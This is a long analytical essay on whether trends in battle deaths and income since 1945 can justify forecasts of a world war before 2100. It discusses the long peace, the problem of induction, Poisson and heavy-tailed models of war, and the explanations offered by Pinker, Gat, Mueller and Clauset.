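# Whether long-run trends in violence and prosperity can predict what a civilisation will do next

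## What a trend says and what a forecast adds

Most arguments about where human civilisation is heading draw on two long records. Deaths in battle have fallen since 1945 as a share of world population, and average income per person has risen for about two centuries. Historians, political scientists, statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about what anyone can infer about the future from such records. They disagree least about the past figures and most about rare catastrophes, which could reverse several generations of gains within a few years. The most concrete form of the question is how probable a world war is before 2100, given that none has broken out since 1945.

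The quiet since 1945 is usually called the "long peace", a phrase the historian John Lewis Gaddis coined in a 1986 article. Gaddis was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other despite provocations that would probably have led to one in an earlier age. *After the Hemoclysm*, a statistical study of two centuries of warfare by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes his description of the post-war decades, which had also seen "a whole series of protracted and devastating limited wars" and the greatest accumulation of weapons in history. He doubted whether most people would call this peace at all. But in a passage reproduced in International Policy Digest's *What Realists Get Wrong About the ‘Long Peace’*, he added that the contemporaries of Metternich and Bismarck might not have thought their own times peaceful either.

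The long peace, in Gaddis's sense, has continued. The political scientist Graham Allison told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that the eightieth anniversary of Japan's surrender would mark the longest peace between great powers in modern history. If China is counted as a great power from 1950, however, the Korean War was a great-power war and the long peace began only in 1953. Smaller wars have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 armed conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states (*UCDP*, 2026). Both figures are the highest since the series began in 1946.

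### Four kinds of statement

People who discuss these records often run together four statements that need quite different support. (The percentages here only illustrate the form.)

| | About war | About income |
|---|---|---|
| Trend claim | Battle deaths per 100,000 people were lower in 1951–2011 than in 1900–1950. | Average income per person was higher in 2022 than in 1820. |
| Process claim | Whatever produces great wars has changed, so the yearly odds of one are now lower. | Economies have acquired a lasting source of growth that they lacked before about 1800. |
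| Forecast | The probability of a world war before 2100 is 15%. | The probability that average income will be higher in 2100 than today is 90%. |
| Guarantee | There can be no more world wars. | Income must go on rising. |

A trend claim requires only an accurate count and a choice of dates and of what to measure. It describes the past, so later events cannot make it false. An observer in 1913 could have said correctly that no great power in Europe had fought another since 1871. That was still true of those years after war broke out in August 1914, but it had not helped to predict the war.

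A process claim adds that the improvement is more than a run of luck. Most of the scholarly disagreement about war concerns this step. Spagat and colleagues point out that the leading statistical critics of the idea that war is declining accept that battle deaths have fallen since the Second World War. These critics deny that the fall is enough to show that the odds have changed.

A forecast also needs a probability and an assumption about how long the present process will last. It needs the probability because "lower than before" could mean 2% or 40%. It needs the assumption because the causes of a trend can change. Someone could believe that alliances, trade and democracy made war less likely after 1945 and still give a high probability of war by 2100, because alliances can break up and democracies can become autocracies. Similarly, a long-lasting source of income growth may still run out.

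The philosopher Karl Popper insisted that a trend is not a law. Past data cannot guarantee that a trend will continue, because they cannot show that nothing will interfere with it. Serious defenders of the claim that war is declining do not offer guarantees. The best known of them, the psychologist Steven Pinker, offered a rather loose forecast when he wrote, in a passage that Spagat and colleagues quote, that a war with 100 million dead is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

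### The records behind the trend claims

Claims about trends in war mostly rest on four lists. Correlates of War's *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) defines an inter-state war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months, and the project's data run from 1816 to 2007. Kristian Gleditsch's 2004 list covers both inter-state and civil wars and keeps the same threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, according to *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0* (Noonan and Teorell, 2023). The Uppsala programme covers armed conflicts involving states from 1946 onwards, and counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Project Mars, compiled by the political scientist Jason Lyall, covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Its threshold is 500 battlefield deaths over the whole war,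 and the belligerents need not be states.

In these lists, "battle deaths" means people killed in fighting. The term usually leaves out deaths from hunger or disease, and often leaves out civilians.

The standard source for income is the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), which has estimates of income per person for 169 countries up to 2022, the earliest for the year 1 AD. There is much more data on income than on world wars, because the income series gains an observation for most countries every year and there have been only two world wars.

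### The problem of induction

Any claim that goes beyond the trend faces what philosophers call the problem of induction. Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what entitles anyone to expect bread to nourish tomorrow because it nourished yesterday. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, since the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because any argument from experience rests on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which makes the argument circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and reports that a significant number of philosophers have agreed with Hume that nobody can justify it. The most famous illustration comes from Bertrand Russell's 1912 chapter *On Induction*, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then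 one day wrings its neck. Russell concluded that repetition can make an expectation more probable but never certain, and that probability is all anyone should look for.

The problem of induction applies equally to optimists and pessimists. A person who expects another world war because the twentieth century had two relies on the Uniformity Principle just as much as a person who expects peace because the last eight decades were peaceful. Knowledge from outside the series makes one induction better than another. In Russell's example, a man who has seen many white swans infers that all swans are white. If he also knows that colour varies widely within animal species, he should trust the pattern less. Likewise, knowing why people keep chickens would have helped Russell's chicken predict its future more than observing a few hundred more meals.

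### Constant odds and quiet spells

Statisticians have a more exact version of the idea that the future will resemble the past, called a stationary process. Its rules and odds stay the same over time, although its results vary. Throws of a die are an example. About 16% of the time, ten throws in a row will produce no six, but the chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six. Events in a Poisson process likewise arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and a quiet spell does not change the odds of the next one.

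If world wars follow a Poisson process, with a 1% chance of one in any year regardless of when the last one ended, the probability of none in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 is 0.99^81, or about 44%. The absence of a world war since 1945 would therefore not be unusual. The probability of at least one in the 73 years from 2027 to 2099 would be about 52%, even if the last world war had ended a month ago. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that wars follow a Poisson process, and Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that wars between states since 1823 are consistent with one. People who think the odds fell after 1945 are claiming that the series has a change point, a date at which the distribution behind the data appears to shift.

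The 1% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a chosen class of past cases, which statisticians call the reference class. Here the reference class is the last two hundred years, which included two world wars. If we use 1901 to 1945 instead, the base rate is two wars in 45 years, or 4.4% a year. The probability of 81 years without a world war then drops from 44% to under 3%, which makes the same peace remarkable.

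Published estimates differ just as widely. The political scientist Jack Levy put the probability of 44 years without war among the great powers at about 0.005, given the experience of the previous five centuries. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, counted pairs of major powers since 1816 and found that stretches of 42 peaceful years made up about a third of the pairs' shared experience. Their figure rises to slightly over half with a shorter definition of the long peace and a more generous treatment of states that lost and regained major-power status. But peace within one pair of states is much easier to achieve than peace within every pair at once, which is what matters for the odds of a world war. Siverson and Ward acknowledge that the long peace looks quite remarkable against the wider baseline.

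### Heavy tails

The sizes of wars raise a separate difficulty from how often they begin. Human heights roughly follow a bell curve, in which most values lie near the average and the chance of an extreme value falls very fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous values are rare but common enough to dominate the total. The usual example is a power law, in which the probability of a size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power, so each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor, however large they already are.

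Clauset asks readers to imagine that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would stand 17 centimetres tall. Nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who walked past these people in random order would see mostly tiny ones, and might well put the average at a few dozen centimetres until a giant raised the estimate.

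War sizes seem to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few wars are far larger than the rest. The wars in Clauset's data range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16 million in the Second World War. Suppose the number of wars falls by two-thirds with each tenfold increase in minimum size. Of 81 wars with at least 1,000 deaths, 27 would have at least 10,000, nine at least 100,000, three at least a million and one at least ten million. That largest war would usually have killed more people than the other eighty together. Average deaths per year would be far lower in any period that didn't include it, even if the odds of such a war had not changed. A heavy-tailed process with constant odds would therefore produce a fall in battle deaths after most great wars.

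The events that matter most for a forecast are tail outcomes, which are so extreme that the record holds few or no cases of them. Observation selection also distorts the record of the very worst outcomes, because only survivors can look back at it. No history book would describe a catastrophe that killed everybody, however likely one had been.

### What a failed test shows

Researchers commonly test a claim that the underlying process has changed by assuming that it hasn't, which is called the null hypothesis. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a conventional level, often 5%, they reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise they fail to reject it, which means the record is compatible with no change but may be equally compatible with a large one.

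Suppose large wars used to break out once a decade on average, and that rate then halved. Over the next sixty years, we would expect six wars at the old rate and three at the new one. At the old rate, there would be two wars or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, so a researcher could reject the null hypothesis of no change only after seeing one war or none. At the halved rate, that would happen about 20% of the time, so the test would miss a real halving about four times out of five.

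A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real change. For Project Mars, Spagat and colleagues found that 61 years of data give a less than even chance of detecting a true 30% fall in the rate of wars above the median size. Clauset did not reject the null hypothesis, but he accepts that 95 wars make for a weak test and that his analysis cannot rule out a change. Readers often mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

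Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher gives each hypothesis a starting probability and then revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. For example, one process claim might be that the yearly odds of a world war are still 1%, and another that they fell to 0.25% after 1945. The 81 years since then without a world war had a probability of 44% under the first claim and 82% under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two claims equally likely should now give the second a probability of about 65%. The chance of a world war before 2100 is 52% under the first claim and about 17% under the second, which gives a weighted forecast of 29%. Without the evidence from those 81 years, the forecast would have been 34%.

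On these assumptions, eight decades of peace shift the forecast by five percentage points. Good evidence about why the peace has held could shift it much more, because it bears directly on the starting probabilities and on whether the lower odds will last until 2100.

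## The view that peace has lasting causes

Scholars have proposed several explanations for why the great powers stopped fighting one another. Steven Pinker credits a mixture of government, commerce and humane ideas, while the Israeli historian of war Azar Gat credits industrial wealth. The political scientist John Mueller argues that war lost its prestige. Joshua Goldstein, a scholar of international relations, gives peacekeeping much of the credit for peace since the Cold War. All four make claims about the process that produced peace. If one of them is right and the cause he names will last, we have grounds for a forecast that the record of peaceful years alone could not justify.

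### Pinker's six declines

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) describes six declines in violence. First, early states suppressed raiding and feuding among the peoples they ruled. Second, homicide in Europe fell steeply between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Third, from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries onwards, governments gave up judicial torture, the burning of heretics and eventually slavery. The fourth is the long peace among great powers and developed states. The fifth, which Pinker considers more tentative, is a fall in civil war and terrorism after the Cold War. The sixth is a fall in smaller-scale violence such as lynching, rape, spousal abuse and cruelty to animals.

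These declines lend one another only limited support. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to the statistician Nassim Taleb's charge that the long peace is an illusion, Pinker insisted that they are separate phenomena that follow very different statistical processes. Nobody expects a sudden, massive return of debtors' prisons, but one war can undo decades of improvement. The fall in homicide, though very well documented, is therefore little help in estimating the odds of a world war.

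The causes Pinker proposes are mostly changes in people's surroundings. In his account, human nature includes lasting motives for violence, such as revenge and sadism, and lasting faculties that restrain them, such as empathy and self-control. Circumstances determine which prevail. States with a monopoly on force made private revenge less necessary, and trade made other people more valuable alive than dead. Women gained influence. Literacy and travel widened people's sympathies, and people applied reason to more of their affairs. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker calls Enlightenment humanism the closest thing available to a unified theory of these changes. The economist Spagat, reviewing a book by one of Pinker's critics, describes the decline Pinker depicts as jagged, reversible and mostly after 1945. Critics sometimes attribute to Pinker the much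 stronger claim that conditions improved steadily for centuries.

Pinker is more cautious about the future than his reputation suggests. He wrote at the start of the book that the decline is "not guaranteed to continue". In the reply to Taleb he called the long peace "a fact about the past", and in his answers to frequently asked questions he wrote that violence might increase. But he also made forecasts in those answers. He wrote that wars between developed states "won't make a comeback any time soon", and that capital punishment and violence against women will most likely go on declining over several decades. He saw a "non-negligible" chance that nuclear weapons could be abolished within 25 to 50 years. He declined to forecast terrorism, civil war or wars involving non-democracies, which he considered too dependent on the actions of individuals. That last group includes a war between the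 United States and China or between Russia and NATO, so apart from his loose remark about a war with 100 million dead, he offers no forecast for the wars that people now fear most.

Pinker supports his case that the odds of war changed after 1945 with evidence beyond the length of the peace. In his reply to Taleb, he noted that wars among great powers and developed states had suddenly fallen almost to zero, and that states had nearly stopped conquering territory. Conscription, length of military service and military spending as a share of GDP had fallen sharply, and developed countries had stopped planning for war with one another. Scholars had pointed out many of these signs more than thirty years earlier, so Pinker did not choose them afterwards to explain a run of luck.

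Signs of this kind are useful because they can change before a war breaks out, and some have worsened. Since 2022 Russia has annexed Ukrainian provinces, Latvia has brought back conscription, and NATO members have agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Relations among rich democracies have changed much less. Still, if shrinking armies were evidence of lower odds of war when Pinker wrote, in about 2012, growing armies are evidence of higher odds now.

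### Gat's modernisation peace

Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, dates the change to 1815 and estimates that wars among industrialising countries fell to about a third of their earlier frequency over the following century. Austria and Prussia, neither of them a democracy, fought a third to a quarter as much as they had in the eighteenth century. The three longest periods of peace among the great powers in the modern era lasted 39 years (1815 to 1854), 43 years (1871 to 1914), and from 1945 to the present. The first two came before nuclear weapons. Gat concludes that the pattern "cannot be accidental".

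Gat argues that modern wars have been no more destructive than ancient ones relative to population and wealth, so he rejects the common idea that war declined because it became too destructive. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its population in the Peloponnesian War, a larger share than Germany lost in the two world wars combined. Rome lost about 50,000 of its 200,000 male citizens of military age in the first three years of the Second Punic War.

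Gat argues that industrialisation made peace more rewarding. Before industry, population growth absorbed every gain in output, so a ruler who wanted more wealth usually had to take it from somebody else. Industrial growth has since raised income per person 30- to 50-fold in the most developed countries, and it allowed neighbours to grow rich at the same time. Because factories produced for sale, foreign trade grew about twice as fast as output, and devastation abroad came to mean losing customers. Open trade also let a country buy the products of land it did not rule. Gat calls the combined effect the modernisation peace, and adds that nuclear weapons, freer trade and liberal democracy have strengthened it since 1945.

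Perhaps Gat's best evidence is that some governments no longer fear invasion. The Netherlands, for example, takes no precautions against a German attack. He says this has never been explained by realists, who expect states to compete for power whatever their wealth or form of government. In Ukraina Moderna's interview *There is a very strong challenge to the liberal world order* (May 2026), he put the threshold for this "zone of peace" at about $20,000 of production per person. Countries above it, he said, no longer have civil wars or fight one another at all, though they still fight poorer countries. Gat's *After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024) uses the same division to answer realists who saw the invasion as proof that they had been right all along, arguing that Russia was never in the zone.

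The fact that the three longest peaces all came after 1815 is weaker evidence than Gat suggests. The modern system of great powers is about five centuries old, and the years since 1815 make up roughly two-fifths of that time. If the odds of war had never changed, each peace would have had about a 40% chance of falling in those years, and there would have been about a 6% chance that all three did. Gat also chose 1815 as the dividing line after seeing the whole record. The lengths of the peaces are more impressive, since together they fill 163 of the 211 years from 1815 to 2026. But those lengths depend on which states count as great powers. In the Correlates of War data, Japan is a major power from 1895, which would mean that the Russo-Japanese War ended the second peace in 1904, after 33 years.

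### Prestige, norms and peacekeepers

Before the First World War, respected writers in Europe and North America routinely praised war as noble, holy and cleansing, and despised peace as materialistic and effeminate. Mueller collects such language in *War is on the Rocks* (2021) to show how far attitudes have moved. He has long compared war to duelling and slavery, which people once considered natural and then came to find contemptible. If he is right, most leaders no longer consider war an option, so they do not need to weigh its consequences each time. Russia invaded Ukraine the year after the article appeared, and the magazine that published it had him revisit his argument in *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2024).

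Gat objects that explanations like Mueller's don't show why condemning war began to work only in the twentieth century, when Buddhists and Christians had condemned it for many centuries without noticeable effect. Gat himself attributes the new attitudes largely to wealth and liberal government. The disagreement matters for forecasting because attitudes that depend on prosperity should last about as long as prosperity does, but attitudes that changed on their own could change back. Mussolini was again praising war as ennobling by 1932, fourteen years after the armistice.

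Fazal (2025), in a review of the research titled *Is War in Decline?*, concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily done so. In her judgement, international norms, laws and institutions have done more to change how governments present war than whether they fight. A government that feels pressure to comply can avoid a formal declaration, or take less territory, and fight anyway. Russia, for example, officially calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". Fazal still sees some hope, because governments that have to talk about war as a bad thing may eventually come to treat it as one.

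Even a sincere change of attitude might not reduce war. Braumoeller, a political scientist who disputes that war has declined, compares countries to committees, whose sensible members sometimes reach a decision that none of them would have made alone. The international system is even more complex, so he calls it a huge logical leap to conclude from the spread of peaceful norms that the world is less violent.

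Goldstein's cause, peacekeeping, is easier to observe. In *Winning the War on War* (2011) he argued that peacekeeping missions, despite well-known failures, helped end wars and keep them from restarting. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found in 2008 that peacekeepers reduce the risk of renewed fighting after a civil war by more than half. *Two Questions* (Cato Unbound, 2011) gives a similar list of causes from the security researcher Andrew Mack: conquest became less profitable, foreign backing for insurgents shrank after the Cold War, and peacekeeping grew. But peacekeeping has little bearing on a world war, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a mission, and no peacekeeping force could separate two of them.

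### From a cause to a forecast

A forecast based on a cause of peace needs evidence that the cause lowers the odds of war, that it is at work now, and that it will still be at work throughout the forecast period. The last of these is itself a forecast about trade, income, alliances or opinion, which are often easier to study than world wars because they can be measured every year. Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, have built projections of armed conflict along these lines. Evidence about causes also arrives sooner than evidence from the series of wars. Someone who believes that trade or alliances keep the peace would have reason to revise their forecast within a year of a trade war or an alliance's collapse.

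A scholar could be right about why the peace has held and still be far too optimistic about 2100, because the cause may not last. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the yearly probability of a world war is 0.25% while the cause is at work and 1% without it. If the cause is certain to last, the probability of a world war from 2027 to 2099 is about 17%. If the cause instead has a 1% chance each year of breaking down permanently, it has a slightly less than even chance of surviving the century, and the probability of a world war rises to about 28%. If a breakdown raised the yearly probability to 4.4%, the rate from 1901 to 1945, instead of 1%, the figure would be about 49%.

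The proposed causes of peace probably differ greatly in how long they will last. In 2013 *International Studies Review* published a forum on the decline of war. The forum's editor, Nils Petter Gleditsch, remarked that scholars agreed more about the decline than about its explanation. Bradley Thayer credited the power of the United States. Jack Levy and William Thompson gave material and institutional changes more weight than ideas, and argued that different kinds of war had followed different paths. American dominance could end within a few decades, whereas industrial society is likely to last longer, so people who agree about the trend may reasonably make different forecasts.

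The dispute has not narrowed much since. In late 2024 Gat published an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, offering in its subtitle an explanation that "refutes or subsumes all others". *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025) is a reaction of about sixty pages, and many of its sixteen authors had already defended accounts of their own. Erik Gartzke had argued that modern states now gain more from trade than from plunder, and that the anticolonial and Cold War rivalries behind most mid-century wars have largely gone. John Oneal had credited democracy, trade and international organisations together. Dale Copeland had argued that trade can cause war as well as prevent it, depending on what leaders expect. Michael Mousseau comes closer than any of them to saying that peace is guaranteed. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Talks That Could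 Have Ended the War in Ukraine* quotes him on a "five-century-long trajectory toward permanent peace and prosperity".

It is impossible to tell from the years since 1945 alone which of them is right, because trade, democracy, nuclear arsenals, American alliances and international organisations all expanded over the same eight decades, and there is no other world to compare with ours. Gat's longer record helps because it includes the nineteenth century, which had industry but no nuclear weapons or American dominance. Pinker similarly compares countries. He doubts that nuclear weapons explain the peace, partly because states without them have also stopped fighting one another. Canada and Spain, for example, never went to war over their fishing dispute.

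Mack's view is that several causes of peace can operate together, but the others would survive the failure of one only if they can fail separately. Open trade, the security of the European democracies and much of the work of international organisations have all relied on American support. Gat said in the 2026 interview that the United States no longer seems willing to stand behind the liberal order it has upheld since 1945. He described the present as "watching a train crash in slow motion" and compared it to 1914 and the 1930s.

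### Would the same reasoning have worked in 1913?

An observer in 1913 could also have made most of Gat's argument. Europe's great powers had not fought one another since 1871, wars among industrialising countries had been rarer for a century, and the proposed cause seemed to be growing stronger. By Gat's figures, exports and imports together had reached about half of GDP in Britain and France and more than a third in Germany. The journalist Norman Angell had become famous a few years earlier for arguing that war between such economies could not be profitable. Pinker correctly says in Angell's defence that he never called war obsolete and worried that leaders might blunder into it for glory. But someone who accepted Angell's economics and looked only at the trade figures would have had no warning of the war that began in 1914.

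Gat explains the world wars by arguing that what had been causing peace weakened. In the late nineteenth century the great powers returned to protectionism and scrambled for colonies, which raised the prospect of a world split into closed imperial markets. Germany and Japan, with little territory of their own, felt a pressing need to break out. Nationalism also often overrode economic interest. This account fits 1939 better than 1914, because the closed blocs formed only in the 1930s, as Gat himself says. In 1913 they were still only a fear, and trade was flourishing.

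Copeland's theory deals with this difficulty more directly. A state that depends on foreign markets and raw materials, and expects to lose access to them, may have more reason to fight than a state that never depended on them. On this theory, our observer should have asked what German leaders expected of the next twenty years. Those expectations are much harder to measure than trade, and an optimist who adopts the theory can no longer treat growing trade as good news in itself.

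Gat could also reply that 1914 does not refute him, because wars had become a third as frequent but had not ended. This is fair, since a sound forecast in 1913 would have given a great war a lower probability than in 1713 without ruling it out. However, the reply works only if the forecast included the chance that nationalism or protectionism would prevail. If these enter the explanation only after a war has broken out, no war could count against the theory.

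### Whether the causes reach the largest wars

Modernisation could prevent most wars without making world wars much rarer. Its peaceful effect is strongest between rich democracies, which are not the countries most likely to start a world war with each other today. France and Germany could become permanently peaceful without any change in the danger of war between the United States and China.

Gat accepts much of this. In his 2019 essay he called the return of authoritarian capitalist great powers perhaps the most significant challenge to the peace. He wrote that China and Russia share in the peace that comes from development and trade but not in the peace among liberal democracies. He also worried that engineered pathogens could let terrorists kill as many people as a nuclear attack would. Wealth and trade among states offer no obvious protection against such terrorism.

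In a related concession to Taleb, Pinker wrote that war can have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more damaging, and that nobody can put an upper limit on that damage. He therefore declined to claim that the world is safer overall. If nuclear deterrence turned out to be the main cause of the peace, which he doubts, nuclear weapons would have made war both less likely and potentially more damaging, and a failure of deterrence would mean a catastrophic nuclear war.

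He does offer some evidence that restraint works at the highest level. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, he argues, both governments looked desperately for a way out and conceded more than they had to. Mueller compares escalation to a ladder on which leaders grow more frightened with each rung and climb back down. This is good evidence about leaders who understand the danger and have time to think, but much weaker evidence about false alarms or a leader who welcomes the risk.

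Mueller and Pinker both believe that Hitler was decisive in causing the Second World War in Europe. Mueller argues that the war would most probably never have happened if Hitler had died in the trenches or in his car crash of 1930. Pinker uses this to suggest that the mid-twentieth century was a run of terrible luck. He may be right, but if the deadliest war on record depended on whether one man survived a car crash, then broad causes of peace such as trade and literacy had limited power to prevent it. The optimists' own account therefore makes it harder to be confident that those causes would prevent a third world war.

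China may provide the clearest test of Gat's thesis. He gives its production per person as $13,000, below his threshold, and says that what happens when it becomes truly affluent is perhaps the most important question of the century. The threshold is less exact than it sounds, because his figure uses market exchange rates, and World Bank estimates adjusted for local prices already put both China and Russia above $20,000. Gat's explanation for Russia is that it lives off raw materials and has no productive sector to offer its neighbours, but this does not apply to China. If wealth and industry are enough to bring peace, the danger of war around China should shrink as it grows richer, even under its present form of government. If the peace among rich countries has depended on their being democracies or allies of the United States, Chinese growth may only produce a stronger rival.

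## The view that decades without a great war prove little

Some statisticians argue that eight decades without a world war are roughly what we should expect even if nothing has made such wars less likely. They argue that very large wars are so rare, and so much larger than the rest, that the record so far would probably look much the same whether or not the odds had fallen. They can still accept that trade, democracy or peacekeeping can prevent wars.

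### Richardson's model

The argument starts from a model that the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed using wars from 1820 to 1945. In it, wars break out at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and their sizes follow a power law that does not change over time.

Clauset fitted this model to the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, a Poisson process has about a 7% chance of producing no new war in any given five-year period.

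Clauset found that the sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53. To calculate how common wars of at least a given size are, we subtract one from the exponent. Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer (10^0.53). The formula predicts that about 15 of the 51 wars would have at least 70,610 battle deaths, 4.4 at least 706,100, and 1.3 at least 7.06 million. The record contains two wars that large, the world wars.

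Each tenfold step up in size therefore divides the number of wars by 3.4 but multiplies the deaths in each by ten, so each size class accounts for about three times as many deaths as the class below it. If there were no limit to the size of a war, the average size would be infinite. According to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, the formula also implies that rare catastrophic wars are not statistically different in any basic way from common smaller ones. The sizes of the world wars are about what we would expect from the number of smaller wars, so the same formula covers them.

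To check the fit, Clauset generated artificial data sets from the fitted formulas and measured how far each differed from them. For war sizes, 78% of the artificial sets differed more than the real data did, which indicates a good fit. For the gaps between wars, the figure was 13%, a poorer fit but still above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the model. Below 7,061 deaths, war sizes deviate slightly from a power law, so different processes may shape smaller wars.

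### How long a run of luck can last

Decades can pass without a great war even when the danger of one is serious. Kristian Gleditsch's list, which includes civil wars, has 362 wars between 1816 and 1945. Two of them, a proportion of about 0.006, were at least as large as the First World War. If every new war has that chance of growing so large, independently of the others, the chance that 200 wars pass without one that large is 0.994^200, or about 30%.

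The list has 212 wars between 1946 and 2007, none of them so large. If each war had a 0.006 chance of growing that large, the chance that none would was about 28%. If the chance per war had fallen to 0.0001 after 1945, the chance that none would was about 98%. The record is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if the risk fell as if it stayed the same. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now give a probability of 78% to the one in which the risk fell.

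But the remaining 22% probability that nothing has changed matters a great deal, because each war would then be sixty times more likely to be huge. The combined chance, under both hypotheses, of at least one huge war in the next 200 wars is about 17%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before counting the peaceful record since 1945, the same calculation would have given 36%. On these assumptions, the record has roughly halved the estimated risk, but 17% is still large.

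### Replaying two centuries of war

Clauset asked how often a stretch as quiet as the long peace would occur if the process behind wars had never changed. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

He then built artificial histories that kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the 95 real ones. A border war might receive the death toll of the Second World War. Because the draws did not depend on the date, a war was as likely to be large after 1945 as before. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained the reverse pattern, ten large wars within 27 years, as in the era of the world wars.

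The 62% comes from a rather generous test, because the quiet stretch could start in any year. A stricter test looks only at the period from 1940. If 24 large wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years about 10% of the time. This still falls short of conventional significance, but it makes the long peace look much less ordinary. It is debatable which test is fairer. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations both arrived in 1945, so there were reasons to expect a change before anybody had seen the peace, which supports testing that period alone. Yet Gaddis named the long peace only after it had lasted four decades, and nobody would have singled out the period if the peace had been short, which supports allowing any starting year.

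How unusual the peace looks also depends on the years before it. Ten of the 19 earlier large wars began between 1914 and 1939. The other nine began in the 91 years from 1823 to 1913, about one every ten years, which is not far from the later rate of one every 12.8. Fagan and his co-authors remark that one might just as well characterise the twentieth century by the "great violence" of its first half. By this count, the years since 1940 are unusual mainly in comparison with the quarter-century before them.

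Clauset also used the model to estimate how long the peace must last before it becomes convincing evidence of change. He extended the artificial histories beyond 2003 by starting new wars at the historical rate, and compared them with a future in which large wars continued to break out only once every 12.8 years. It took about another hundred years before 95% of the artificial histories had more large wars than this peaceful future. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less. Russia's war in Ukraine has far exceeded 26,625 battle deaths, but one such war is consistent with Clauset's peaceful future, which includes a large war about every 13 years.

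The wait is long partly because the model uses so little information. In a 2018 Nautilus interview, *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, Clauset gave the wait as 100 to 140 years and said that a richer model, with information on where wars were fought, by whom and why, might shorten it. Dates and death tolls alone do not show whether a war was between France and Germany or between two states that have never been at peace for long.

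### Why would the odds stay constant?

If the odds of a large war really have been stable since 1823, that needs explaining, because the number of states, the world's population, technology and methods of fighting have all changed enormously since then. Clauset calls the stability a profound mystery for which he has no explanation.

He suggests that peace in one region may have been offset by more war elsewhere. After 1945 the European powers settled into peace while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The peace in Europe may even have helped cause the wars elsewhere. He also suggests that some causes of peace may eventually produce causes of war. Economic ties, for example, may provoke a nationalist backlash. In its account of his 2018 paper, the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes his view that human agency is critical in particular wars, but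 that the international system moderates its effect on long-term patterns.

The regional explanation makes it harder to use the model to forecast a world war. If Europe became more peaceful while other regions became less so, the process did change, and the constant total is partly a coincidence. The number of large wars could also stay constant while the countries fighting them change. A war between two regional powers can kill 27,000 soldiers without much risk of a world war. Clauset's test gives it the same weight as a war of that size between the United States and China, which would be far more dangerous.

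Clauset himself doubts that the same rules applied much further back. Nautilus reports that, if the model held indefinitely, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years. Clauset reasoned that human history is long enough for such a war to have happened already, so the rules must have changed at some time before the past two centuries. The world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, which weakens his argument because such a war was impossible before then. But the argument still exposes a flaw in using a power law with no upper limit, which allows wars to kill more people than exist.

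### Two thousand years and a limit on deaths

Nassim Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo, a specialist in applied probability, built that limit into their analysis. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. Each killed at least 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. The conflicts include civil wars and, to match earlier work, the mass killings under Stalin and Mao.

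Historians' figures for many of these events are very uncertain. For example, estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million dead. Cirillo and Taleb therefore treated each toll as a range and repeatedly picked values at random between its lowest and highest estimates. The shape of the distribution hardly changed when they did this, or when they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. An advantage of studying the shape of a heavy tail is that doubling or halving a few death tolls makes little difference to how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

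To compare wars from different centuries, the study converts each death toll into the number of deaths that would make up the same share of the world's population in 2015. The Second World War's toll rises from about 73 million to 228 million. No conflict in the data killed a larger share of humanity than China's Three Kingdoms wars, at about 19%.

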